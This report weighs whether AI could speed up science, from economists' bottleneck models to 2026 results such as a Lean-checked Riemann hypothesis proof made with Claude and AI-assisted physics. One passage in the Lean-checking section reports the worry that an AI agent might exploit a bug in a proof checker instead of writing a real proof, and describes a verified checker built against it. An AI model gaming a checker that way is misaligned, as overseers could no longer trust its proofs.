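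With the elasticities in the table, a fixed allowance of this kind can be far too small. Suppose experiments did not increase at all and *F* took the place of research effort. With ten million times the thinking and an elasticity of 1, *F* would rise 3,200-fold, more than the required 620 to 1,000. At 0.9, *F* would rise only 128-fold, which is not enough. At 0.5, it would only double. Technology would then grow about 1.7 times as fast at first, and more slowly later as ideas became harder to find.

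Forethought allows for more and better experiments, though. It expects very high returns from new laboratories and robots, and thinks it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the most useful experiments. Simulations could replace some experiments, and AI could reanalyse old data. With an elasticity of 0.5, these measures together would have to make experimental work about 310 times as productive within ten years, an increase of 78 per cent a year. Even if better design made each experiment ten times as informative, laboratories would have to run 31 times as many. That is imaginable for some methods, since the cost of reading a genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude in about two decades, but much harder to imagine for particle accelerators or trials with patients.

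Existing data are also a limited resource. Duraisamy estimates that the protein structures AlphaFold was trained on took about 100,000 years of doctoral students' work to produce. An AI can exploit such a collection very quickly, but then someone has to make new measurements.

A footnote to Forethought's paper contains a less favourable calculation, suggested by the economist Philip Trammell. In it, a growing population of AI researchers does the easily divided tasks first and increasingly has to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence, so progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. Ten million times the effort then makes technology grow about 13 times as fast as today, but only if ideas get no harder to find. Otherwise, according to the footnote, "the case no longer seems clear".

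### Economists who expect bottlenecks to bind

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) argues that bottlenecks can, but need not, prevent explosive growth when AI automates the production of ideas. The argument builds on an observation by the economist William Baumol. When one industry becomes much more productive, its goods get cheaper and its share of the economy shrinks, as happened to farming, while slowly improving services take up a growing share. Growth then depends increasingly on whatever is essential and hard to improve. In one of the paper's examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, until people do almost none. The economy nevertheless grows at a steady rate, and people still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are indispensable. In research, the same mechanism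 would make hypotheses almost free, and laboratories would spend nearly all their money on experiments.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of the research organisation Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy and much less from automating research, partly because research takes more than abstract reasoning.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, quantify the effect of weak links, meaning essential tasks that limit everything else. Their model, fitted to US data, includes the automation of both ordinary production and research. In the model, growth speeds up for at least 75 years, but so slowly that output is only 4 per cent above its old path by 2040 and 19 per cent above it by 2060. The results for the first 75 years are very similar whether machines eventually do everything, in which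 case income becomes infinite in finite time, or people keep a few tasks for ever.

Jones and Tonetti call these figures very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in the past. More fundamentally, the figures do not refute Forethought because the two start from different assumptions. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation spreads at a pace that fits the historical record, whereas Forethought begins with AI that can already do all the thinking in research. Someone who believes that such AI will arrive within a few years could accept the economists' account of weak links and still reject their dates.

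Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, model a milder form of bottleneck. They treat scientific productivity as the product of four terms, one each for finding questions, finding ideas, designing tests and carrying them out. If testing becomes half as productive, so does science as a whole. But no single term caps the product, so a thousandfold improvement in finding ideas would make science a thousand times as productive even if testing never improved. They do not expect gains that large, because they assume that some stages will still need human judgement for about ten years. They would call AI's effect transformational if it raised economic growth from 2 to 4 per cent a year.

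### What the estimates of the elasticity show

Jones and Tonetti cite 2025 work by the economist Alwyn Young that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.4 to 0.5 for the economy in general. If thinking and experiments were related in the same way, unlimited thinking would not quite double output.

The only research field with much direct evidence is AI itself, where the experiments are computer runs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, compared wages with the price of computing power ("compute") at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and checked how the companies' mix of staff and research compute changed with that ratio. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimated elasticity of substitution was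 2.58. If that estimate is right, thinking and compute replace each other easily, and AI systems could greatly speed up AI research without more chips.

They then counted experiments at close to the scale of the largest models instead of raw compute, because a realistic test of a new method has to grow as AI models grow. The cost of these experiments had risen faster than the cost of staff, and the estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. In their model, AI could then improve itself explosively on fixed hardware only if ideas became easier to find as technology advanced, which is the opposite of what Bloom and colleagues found.

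Both estimates come from the same 27 observations, one per company per year, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu took a reported split of OpenAI's 2024 compute between research and training and applied it to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so they warn that the lower estimate could be badly wrong. The higher estimate rests on better data, but it changed a great deal when they accounted for model size, which should not have affected it.

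Most recent work assumes a value for the elasticity of substitution in research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that this elasticity is between zero and one for the tasks of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour and three uses of compute (experiments, training and running the models) as possible bottlenecks that could weaken the returns as AI improves. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes an elasticity of one between scientists and compute, and tests how much its results depend on that assumption.

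These figures come from AI companies, not from biology laboratories or particle accelerators. An AI company with enough chips can start another computer run the same afternoon, but a biologist cannot produce another colony of ageing mice that quickly, so the elasticity in biology may well be lower. Particle physics resembles Whitfill and Wu's less hopeful case, since each new generation of experiments has tended to need a larger machine. The companies' data also cover only ten years of changes in prices and budgets, and nobody knows whether an elasticity measured over that range would still hold if thinking became ten million times more plentiful.

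### Whether inventions remove bottlenecks

Models with a fixed elasticity and fixed experiments leave out the invention of new tools. Microscopes, gene sequencers and computers each made easy work of steps that had held up research. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* raises this objection to Amodei, asking how anyone could be confident, for most of his bottlenecks, that there is no way to speed them up or get round them.

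Jones and Tonetti's historical analysis supports this objection more than their forecast suggests. They calculated that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but their existing machines had continued to improve, essentially all the growth in productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) up to 2023 would have disappeared. Faster machines for the same tasks would have achieved little because the tasks still done by hand would have limited overall output, so growth depended on automating those tasks one after another.

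The same history also shows how slowly this works. Businesses removed many bottlenecks over those seven decades, but growth did not take off because other tasks became the weak links. But thinking was scarce throughout the period. The record cannot show how much of the delay came from the time inventors needed to have the ideas, which a superintelligence could cut, and how much came from building and installing the machines.

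Even a well-designed instrument takes time to build. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and sent the first beam round it in 2008. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines how such delays affect a process that builds on its own results. Ord discusses AI that designs better AI, but his argument applies equally to instruments that help people build better instruments. He calls the time each round takes the generation time. If the generation time stays fixed, growth can be very fast, but it cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvement in each round.

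Suppose each new instrument is ten times as good as the last. A decade allows five generations and a hundred-thousandfold improvement if each generation takes two years, but only one generation and a tenfold improvement if each takes ten. A superintelligence could gain a great deal by making equipment that is small and quick to build, and much less in a field that needs a 27-kilometre tunnel. Ord expects any period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when people or machines can no longer shorten the time between generations.

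Forethought answers that robots would eventually build both the equipment and the factories for more robots. But people would have to help build the first capable robots, mostly with existing equipment, so *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects the industrial expansion to start fairly gradually.

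## Machine-checked proofs and closed tests in mathematics and physics

Pure mathematics needs no experiments, so it shows what AI can achieve when thinking is almost the only input. Its most famous open problem was the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Within a day, the people who maintain the proof-checking language Lean declared it correct, although Alpöge does not yet understand all of it.

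### What the hypothesis says

Primes become rarer as numbers grow. They make up 25 per cent of the numbers up to 100 but only 7.8 per cent of those up to a million. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and a smooth formula called the logarithmic integral gives 78,628, about 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis, if true, limits how large such errors can become.

It concerns the zeta function, which for complex numbers *s* with a real part above 1 is

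ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …

Leonhard Euler showed that this sum over all whole numbers equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − *p*<sup>−*s*</sup>), for each prime *p*, so the function contains information about the primes. Riemann extended the function to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis states that all these other zeros have a real part of 1/2, which puts them on a single line in the complex plane.

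Each zero on or near that line adds a wave to the count of primes up to *x*, with a height that grows roughly like *x*<sup>*b*</sup>, where *b* is the zero's real part. If *b* is always 1/2, the error of the formula stays below √*x* × ln(*x*)/8π for every *x* above 2,657. For the primes up to 10<sup>24</sup>, that limit is about one part in eight billion. A single zero off the line would eventually cause much larger errors. By 2021 computers had checked more than twelve trillion zeros and found no exception, but there are infinitely many zeros, so such checks cannot prove that all of them lie on the line.

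### Six weeks with Claude

In Anthropic's first attempt, in August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but did prove that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6 per cent, according to Anthropic. Scientific American reported that it had tried 650 ideas that did not work. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said at the time that none of these approaches offered a path to the full hypothesis. Even a proof that 100 per cent of the zeros lie on the line would not have proved the hypothesis, because a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros do not change the percentage. In October an AI proved the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which says that no zero has a real part above some fixed number smaller than 1. Human experts have worked through that argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis.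 What Happens Now?* (2026).

Alpöge started instead from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a statement similar to the Riemann Hypothesis, in a simpler kind of mathematics where polynomials play the part of whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses a technique from calculus that works on polynomials but not on whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced this technique with transformations applied one after another, and that Claude determined how many the argument required. The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science (2026). Alpöge says that Claude far outpaced him near the end, and warns that his own summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

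Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a newspaper report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Nobody outside the project can say how well Claude would have done alone. The account of who did what comes from Alpöge, whose employer sells Claude and was about to list its shares, as Mint (2026) notes. He did not name the version of Claude in his announcement, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Maynard's remark may also have been correct for the methods of August, since a person proposed the different route that succeeded. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what a leading mathematician and an AI can do together, but weaker evidence of what an AI can do unaided.

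### How Lean checked the proof

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. A small program called the kernel checks each step of a Lean proof against fixed logical rules, whereas an AI model produces plausible text by statistical means. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls the kernel "formalistic, hyper-literal and remorseless".

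The kernel confirms only that a proof establishes the statement in the file, which may not be the statement people have in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the theorem is false if it is written for all natural numbers, because 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. Lean still accepts this version as a well-formed statement and would reject only attempts to prove it.

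Buzzard lists four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially one that an AI wrote. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Could it be exploiting a fault in Lean? The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four in the proof's favour.

The statement was the easiest to settle. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported twenty months earlier. The one-line statement is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted that line before Alpöge had a proof, so he could not have tailored it to his argument. Volunteers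 then wrote a separate file containing only this statement, and two independent tools confirmed that his library proves that exact statement. Dozens of people compiled his library and got identical results.

The fourth question had become more pressing during 2026. AI models had grown very good at finding bugs, and people found several in Lean's kernel and in rival checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls the worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug because that was easier than writing a real proof, though he has not seen one do so without instructions. He responded by building con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. That guarantee assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent; an inconsistency would cast doubt on much other mathematics as well as the Riemann proof.

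The Lean and Mathlib communities ran con-leche, Lean's own kernel and several other checkers on an export of the proof that could not run hidden code. One of these checkers finished in 28 minutes, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Different people wrote the checkers in different programming languages, so they are unlikely to all share the same bug. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran his own tests on all 175,187 files of the library. His completed runs had found no errors by 22 November, though two additional runs had not finished, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

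### What the proof settles

Mathematicians have proved many theorems on the condition that the Riemann hypothesis, or a generalised version of it, is true. Alpöge's library also contains a proof of the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are relatives of the zeta function and describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 19, 23, the primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. In 1976, Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but its reliability depended on this version of the hypothesis, which has now been proved.

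Other conditional theorems assume the hypothesis for wider families of functions, which the library does not cover. One concerns a conjecture by Emil Artin, which implies that for infinitely many primes *p*, the decimal expansion of 1/*p* repeats only after *p* − 1 digits, as 1/7 does after six. The conjecture remains open unless someone extends the proof to those wider families.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. The solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Posting a Lean library on a personal website does not start the two-year wait. The research took six weeks and the main checks took a day, but the prize cannot be awarded before late 2028.

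### Other results of 2026 and how far people have checked them

In July, before the Riemann proof, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when other polynomials can reverse the effect of a set of polynomials. Several mathematicians have independently verified the disproof, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

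Another Clay Institute prize problem is whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids such as water. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had proved such a breakdown for a fluid under an outside force. Computational Complexity (2026) reported that the company had put the whole result into Lean. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had published related work with Alpöge. They had Lean proofs of three results but held back a fourth, on a variant of the Navier–Stokes equations, because its verification had not finished. On 20 November they announced a solution stronger than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The certificate that the Lean communities issued the next day covers only the Riemann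 proof.

People have checked OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers much less evenly. According to Xena, 290 of the papers, or 40 per cent, came with Lean code, though it also gives the share as around 45 per cent. For about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Three papers without Lean code have been withdrawn because of a sign error. By 12 November nobody had systematically checked the rest against Buzzard's four questions, although he saw no reason to expect failures.

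Even a complete Lean proof can leave doubt about whether its formal statement matches the intended theorem. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages. To confirm that Axiom proved the right theorem, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the hardest ones carefully. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right, because a wrong list would probably have been impossible to prove complete. The Riemann hypothesis is unusually easy to check in this respect because its statement is a single line.

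### Proofs too long to read

Alpöge also has a machine-written version of his proof in ordinary mathematical prose. It is more than 250,000 pages long, and reading it at ten pages an hour for 2,000 hours a year would take twelve and a half years.

Mathematicians have met a milder form of this problem before. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved the Kepler conjecture, that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than the way greengrocers stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after four years a panel of twelve referees was only 99 per cent certain of it. Hales therefore set out to have a computer check every step, which took until 2014. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that this formal proof took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In August 2026, Claude translated a proof of Fermat's Last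 Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Machine checking can now make people more certain of a proof they cannot read than refereeing once made them of readable proofs.

Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and they wanted more from a proof than certainty. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a solution should require new mathematics or a new link between distant areas. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile expects a proof to complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics, if people understand it. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. His objection is about how mathematicians should behave and does not count against the proof's correctness.

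Conrad's former doctoral student Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete 900-page draft of a different proof on the same day, after almost twelve years of work without AI. Conrad considers it credible and without major gaps. If it holds up, people will have a proof they can follow, regardless of what happens to Alpöge's.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has repeated the checks on the Riemann proof, and researchers are trying to turn its code into shorter explanations. Pruning cut another AI-written proof, on the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions, from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. A similar reduction would still leave the Riemann proof with nearly seven million lines, so people will need to find the ideas in it as well as cut the repetition. A more capable AI could help with that, but people would still have to read what it writes.

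In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other leading specialists in formal proof support a coordinated effort to put mathematics into formal code, but warn that doing so as quickly as possible would waste resources and probably cause lasting damage.

### Why mathematics moved first

A mathematician or a program can check a proof without any new data, so AI developers can raise the chance of solving a problem by using more computing power to make more attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 1,000. In 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999<sup>5,000</sup>, or 99.3 per cent, and a perfect checker picks out the correct proof. If the checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in a hundred, the same 5,000 attempts produce about five correct answers and fifty wrong ones that also pass the check. Somebody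 then has to sort them, and further attempts only add more answers to sort.

Checking matters even more for long arguments. If each page of a 250,000-page draft had one chance in 10,000 of containing a fatal mistake, the whole draft would have about one chance in 70 billion of being sound. With Lean, a model can find each mistake as it occurs and try again. Many copies of the model can also work at once, because each can rely on results that others have proved. According to Anthropic, a team of Claude agents in the Fermat project wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's work and proved the statements in parallel. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line goal.

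Physicists have no equivalent of a proof checker for their theories. A program can confirm that a prediction follows from a theory's equations, but only observation can show whether those equations describe nature. A physicist searching for a unified theory is trying to find its axioms, whereas a mathematician knows the axioms before starting.

### Closed tests in physics

Much of a theoretical physicist's work is calculating from known equations, and AI has done almost as well at this as in mathematics. Suvrat Raju, of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, built a test called TheoPhysEval from 50 problems that physicists had solved but never published, so no model could have memorised the answers from the internet. Each problem was meant to take a leading expert about a day, as Understanding AI reports.

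In September 2026 the leading models solved about 60 per cent of the problems then available. On the full set, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 90 per cent from a single prompt per problem. Raju's team then gave it the human solutions to the problems it had missed and prompted it to find its mistakes. Its responses located the mistakes in the human solutions instead, and in all but one case this was correct. Its corrected score was 49 out of 50, and the remaining problem was something of a trick question. Each correct answer cost less than $3 in computing, so the equivalent of about 50 days of expert work cost under $150.

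So roughly one in ten of the experts' own answers must have contained an error. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of them, now uses Astra to review his old papers, and it finds something to comment on in almost every one. Raju plans no second version of the test because contributors gave him the hardest problems they could, and he believes AI has reached the limit of the well-defined calculations that people can do.

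Researchers at Yale University and elsewhere found the same fault in published tests. They examined 250 answers that six widely used physics benchmarks had marked wrong, and only 12 contained a physics error by the model, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*. The rest were marked wrong because of faulty questions, ambiguous definitions, incorrect reference answers or graders who rejected correct solutions. One model's score on the CritPt benchmark rose from about 32 per cent to 94.4 per cent.

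The two CritPt scores are not comparable, though, because the higher one covers only the 54 problems that the researchers kept. It also counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. A model with a 51 per cent chance on every attempt would score 94.4 per cent under this rule if its attempts were independent. Real attempts tend to fail on the same problems, so the model's success rate on a single attempt was probably higher than 51 per cent, but the score alone is not enough to calculate it.

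Both teams looked for human mistakes where the model and the answer key disagreed, which can only raise the model's score. The model and the key can also share a wrong answer, though this should be rare for a long calculation with an exact result, unless the mistake is a natural one for both people and the model to make. A larger limitation is that every problem in these tests had a clear question that people had already established was answerable.

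### Where a clear question is missing

The results of 2026 are the best evidence yet that AI can solve problems that have defeated people for generations, when those problems need only reasoning. The Riemann hypothesis needed no new measurement, and an AI weaker than a superintelligence helped to settle it in weeks. These results do not give a success rate, because announcements of proofs seldom list all the problems on which the same model failed. They do make it much harder to argue that an old problem must be out of reach because the best human minds have failed to solve it.

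Choosing the question is a different skill from answering it. Daniel Harlow, a physicist at MIT, told Understanding AI that most of the work in his area is figuring out what to do, and that by the time he has something to calculate he is about 95 per cent done. He finds AI useful mainly for learning about other parts of physics. John Sous, one of the Yale researchers, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard, but says it is unclear whether it can carry out research from beginning to end. He thinks the interesting physics begins when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it.

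When a question needs new data, faster reasoning helps only if experiments can produce the data quickly enough. The News International reports that Logan Wright's group at Yale lets Claude control laser pulses aimed at rubidium atoms and collect the results, and that one night can yield what would take a person a week. Claude can try another pulse at once because the apparatus already exists and responds in moments. AI could propose a theory of quantum gravity just as quickly, and its algebra could pass every check, but physicists have no comparable apparatus to test it.

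## Case reports from the search for a unified physical theory

Five days after Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI, posted a proposed quantum theory of gravity he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. A day later Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London who works on a rival theory, replied that the paper does not come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. Physics has no equivalent of Lean's kernel to settle such a dispute, so physicists have to examine what a theory assumes and whether any experiment could contradict it.

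### Why gravity and quantum theory are hard to combine

General relativity describes gravity, and quantum theory describes matter, electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. Physicists rarely need both theories at once, but they do for the inside of a black hole and the first moments of the universe. A theory of quantum gravity would cover those cases. A unified physical theory would also have to account for the other forces and the known particles.

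To predict how two particles scatter off each other, a physicist adds up contributions from every way it can happen. In some of these, extra particles appear for a moment and vanish, forming what physicists call a loop. The extra particles can have any energy, and the sum over all energies is often infinite. For electromagnetism, physicists learned in the 1940s to absorb the infinities into a few measurable quantities, such as the charge and mass of the electron.

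The same method fails for gravity, because gravity gets stronger as the energy rises. Its strength in a collision of energy *E* is roughly

(*E*/*E*<sub>P</sub>)<sup>2</sup>,

where *E*<sub>P</sub>, the Planck energy, is about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> GeV. (One GeV is roughly the energy contained in the mass of a proton.) Each further loop brings in another factor of this kind, and with it new infinities that require new measured constants. Marc Goroff and Augusto Sagnotti showed in 1985 that such infinities arise at two loops even for gravity without any matter. Near the Planck energy, a physicist would have to measure infinitely many constants before predicting anything.

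String theorists replace point-like particles with tiny vibrating strings. Strings meet over a small region instead of at a point, which removes the infinities. One pattern of vibration behaves like the graviton, the particle that would carry gravity. Other patterns could be the other particles, so string theory is also a candidate for a unified theory. But physicists mostly know it through approximations that hold when strings interact weakly, and these do not determine the full theory.

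In loop quantum gravity, physicists apply quantum rules directly to geometry, so that areas and volumes have smallest units. They have not yet shown that these units add up to the smooth spacetime of general relativity. Supporters of asymptotic safety hope that at very high energies the theory's infinitely many constants all depend on a few. Oppenheim's "postquantum" theory leaves gravity unquantised but makes it fluctuate at random.

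### The missing measurements

The Large Hadron Collider collides protons at 13,600 GeV. The Planck energy is about 10<sup>15</sup> times higher. An accelerator ring that reached it with the same magnets would be about 2,500 light years in circumference, even if the protons lost no energy on the way. In the collider's collisions, gravity's strength is about 10<sup>−30</sup> by the formula above, which is far too weak to notice.

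At everyday energies, physicists can ignore all but the first few unknown constants, and they have calculated the leading quantum correction to Newton's law. For two masses a metre apart, it changes their gravitational energy by about three parts in 10<sup>70</sup>. Even if physicists could measure this change, it would not help them choose between string theory and loop quantum gravity, because any quantum theory that turns into general relativity at low energies should give the same correction.

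Very occasionally, astronomers can test an idea about quantum gravity without a more powerful accelerator. Some physicists had suggested that quantum gravity slows a photon by a fraction of about *E*/*E*<sub>P</sub>, where *E* is the photon's energy and *E*<sub>P</sub> is the Planck energy. For a photon of 31 GeV, that is less than three parts in 10<sup>18</sup>, but over a journey of seven billion years the delay would grow to about a second. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope detected such a photon from a distant explosion, less than nine tenths of a second after the explosion's first light arrived. This ruled out a delay of the suggested size. Theorists had come up with the idea of using a long journey to magnify a tiny effect, which made the test possible at energies far below the Planck energy.

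### Gluons, gravitons and nine loops

In an early case, the physicist Steve Hsu announced in December 2025 that *Physics Letters B* had published a paper based on original work by GPT-5. The Columbia mathematician Peter Woit recounts in *Theoretical Physics Slop*, a post on his blog *Not Even Wrong*, that Oppenheim read the paper and eventually concluded it was wrong. Oppenheim warned at the time that more such papers would pass peer review because they look technically correct.

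A result from February 2026 has held up better. It concerns the amplitudes of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use amplitudes to calculate how likely each outcome of a collision is. According to a textbook argument, the simplest contribution to the amplitude is zero if one gluon spins one way relative to its motion and all the others spin the opposite way. Alfredo Guevara, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger suspected an exception when the gluons' directions line up in a particular way. They calculated the amplitudes for this case by hand for up to six gluons, but the formulas were too complicated for them to see the pattern.

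GPT-5.2 Pro found a special case in which the formulas became simple and used it to guess a single formula for any number of gluons. An unreleased model then proved the guess, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026). The proof took the model about 12 hours, and the physicists spent a week checking it by hand, the Harvard Gazette (2026) reports. Strominger told the Gazette that he briefly felt he was "working with a creative person". Matt von Hippel, a former particle theorist who now writes about science, complains in *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You’d Like* (4 gravitons, 2026) that it is hard to tell from the paper how impressed to be, because it mentions AI only briefly. He had to get the details from the press release and from posts by Alex Lupsasca, a co-author who works at OpenAI.

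In March, OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) reported the matching result for gravitons. The result required new techniques, which the model introduced itself. According to Latent Space, the model produced the paper from simple prompts in less than three days, but the physicists then took three weeks to verify it.

Both results are valid mathematics about real theories, but they are far from resolving the difficulty described above. They cover only "tree" amplitudes, which have no loops and so none of gravity's infinities. The exceptions also occur only if the particles' momenta are complex numbers or if spacetime has two dimensions of time, so no collider could show them.

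In September, Anthropic used its Claude Science system for a nine-loop calculation that von Hippel had publicly named as one that would make him take notice. He writes in 4 gravitons that the work cost about $1,000, nearly all for running the language model rather than the calculation itself. He discloses that Anthropic paid him for an article about it. He was less surprised than he expected other people to be, because physicists had refined the recipe over several papers, and another group got most of the same result at about the same time with much less help from AI. He thinks a problem is probably within AI's reach if a physicist could solve it with better programming skills or expertise from another field.

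### Putting the weak force on a grid

Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI for a year, used AI this way in October. He worked on the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and every force except gravity. For the strong force, physicists can replace continuous spacetime with a grid of points, which keeps every quantity finite and lets a computer do the calculations. For fifty years they have been unable to do the same for the weak nuclear force, because it acts only on "left-handed" particles, which spin in one direction relative to their motion. On a simple grid, every left-handed particle acquires an unwanted right-handed partner.

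In 1998 Martin Lüscher worked out a simpler case, in which the force behaves more like electromagnetism. Craig proposed a strategy for extending Lüscher's result to forces like those in the Standard Model. After several rounds of changes with Astra and outside experts, the strategy became a proof that Craig describes as led by Astra. Craig wrote some sections of the 123-page paper himself and heavily rewrote Astra's proof in others. He and his colleagues also proposed tests of the method, including a check in Lean, which Astra carried out.

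Woit notes in Not Even Wrong that Craig had apparently never published on such grids and that Astra acted as a mathematician collaborator. He considers the result a modest advance that will not allow practical calculations. Matt Strassler, a particle theorist, suggests in a 31 October post on Planet Musings (2026) that it might lead to a simulation method, which would make it very valuable. Neither Woit nor Strassler has worked through the proof.

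On 26 October OpenAI made a much larger claim, announcing a rigorous proof that certain quantum field theories exist, including the theory of the strong force and what it called "a unified completion of the Standard Model" (quoted in Not Even Wrong). A theory exists in this sense if its equations make mathematical sense without approximations. Strassler responded that physicists already knew this about the strong force from experiment, though a proof is nice to have.

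OpenAI first gave the material only to a group of five physicists around the Nobel laureate David Gross, who released its 1,147 pages about a month later. Woit, in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* on his blog Not Even Wrong, rejects the description "unified completion". The theory belongs to the SU(5) family, which joins the three forces other than gravity. But it has no Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in the Standard Model, and no mechanism to split the single force into the three we observe. The assessments from Gross's group mainly check that the Lean code matches the written claims, and those on the strong force and SU(5) are highly incomplete.

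Physicists needed experiments to test SU(5), because even a complete proof would not have made it true. The original version, proposed in 1974, implied that protons decay. Physicists watched large tanks of water for such decays, saw none, and by the mid-1980s had ruled out the simplest version.

### A quantum theory of empty space

*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) applies quantum rules to gravity in four dimensions. It starts from a causal diamond, the region containing every event that can receive a signal from one chosen event and send a signal to a second, later event. Two surfaces called "null cones" enclose this region. A flash of light traces out one as it spreads from the first event, and the other as it converges on the second.

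In general relativity, the starting values on a surface must satisfy equations called constraints, which are unusually simple on a null cone. Chandrasekaran solves these constraints first and then quantizes the quantities that remain free. To describe a larger region, he joins diamonds by summing over all the quantum states their shared boundary could have.

He claims that each of these sums is finite. As a check, he calculates the amplitude for a pair of gravitons to appear and vanish, and gets a finite formula where the usual method gives infinity. A simple integral shows how that can happen. The area under the curve *e*<sup>−*gx*</sup>/(1 + *x*), from *x* = 0 onwards, is about 4.1 when *g* is 0.01. A physicist who treats *g* as small and starts by setting it to 0 gets the area under 1/(1 + *x*), which is infinite. Here the infinity comes from the approximation, not the quantity itself.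 A theory like Chandrasekaran's would have to show that all of gravity's infinities are of this kind.

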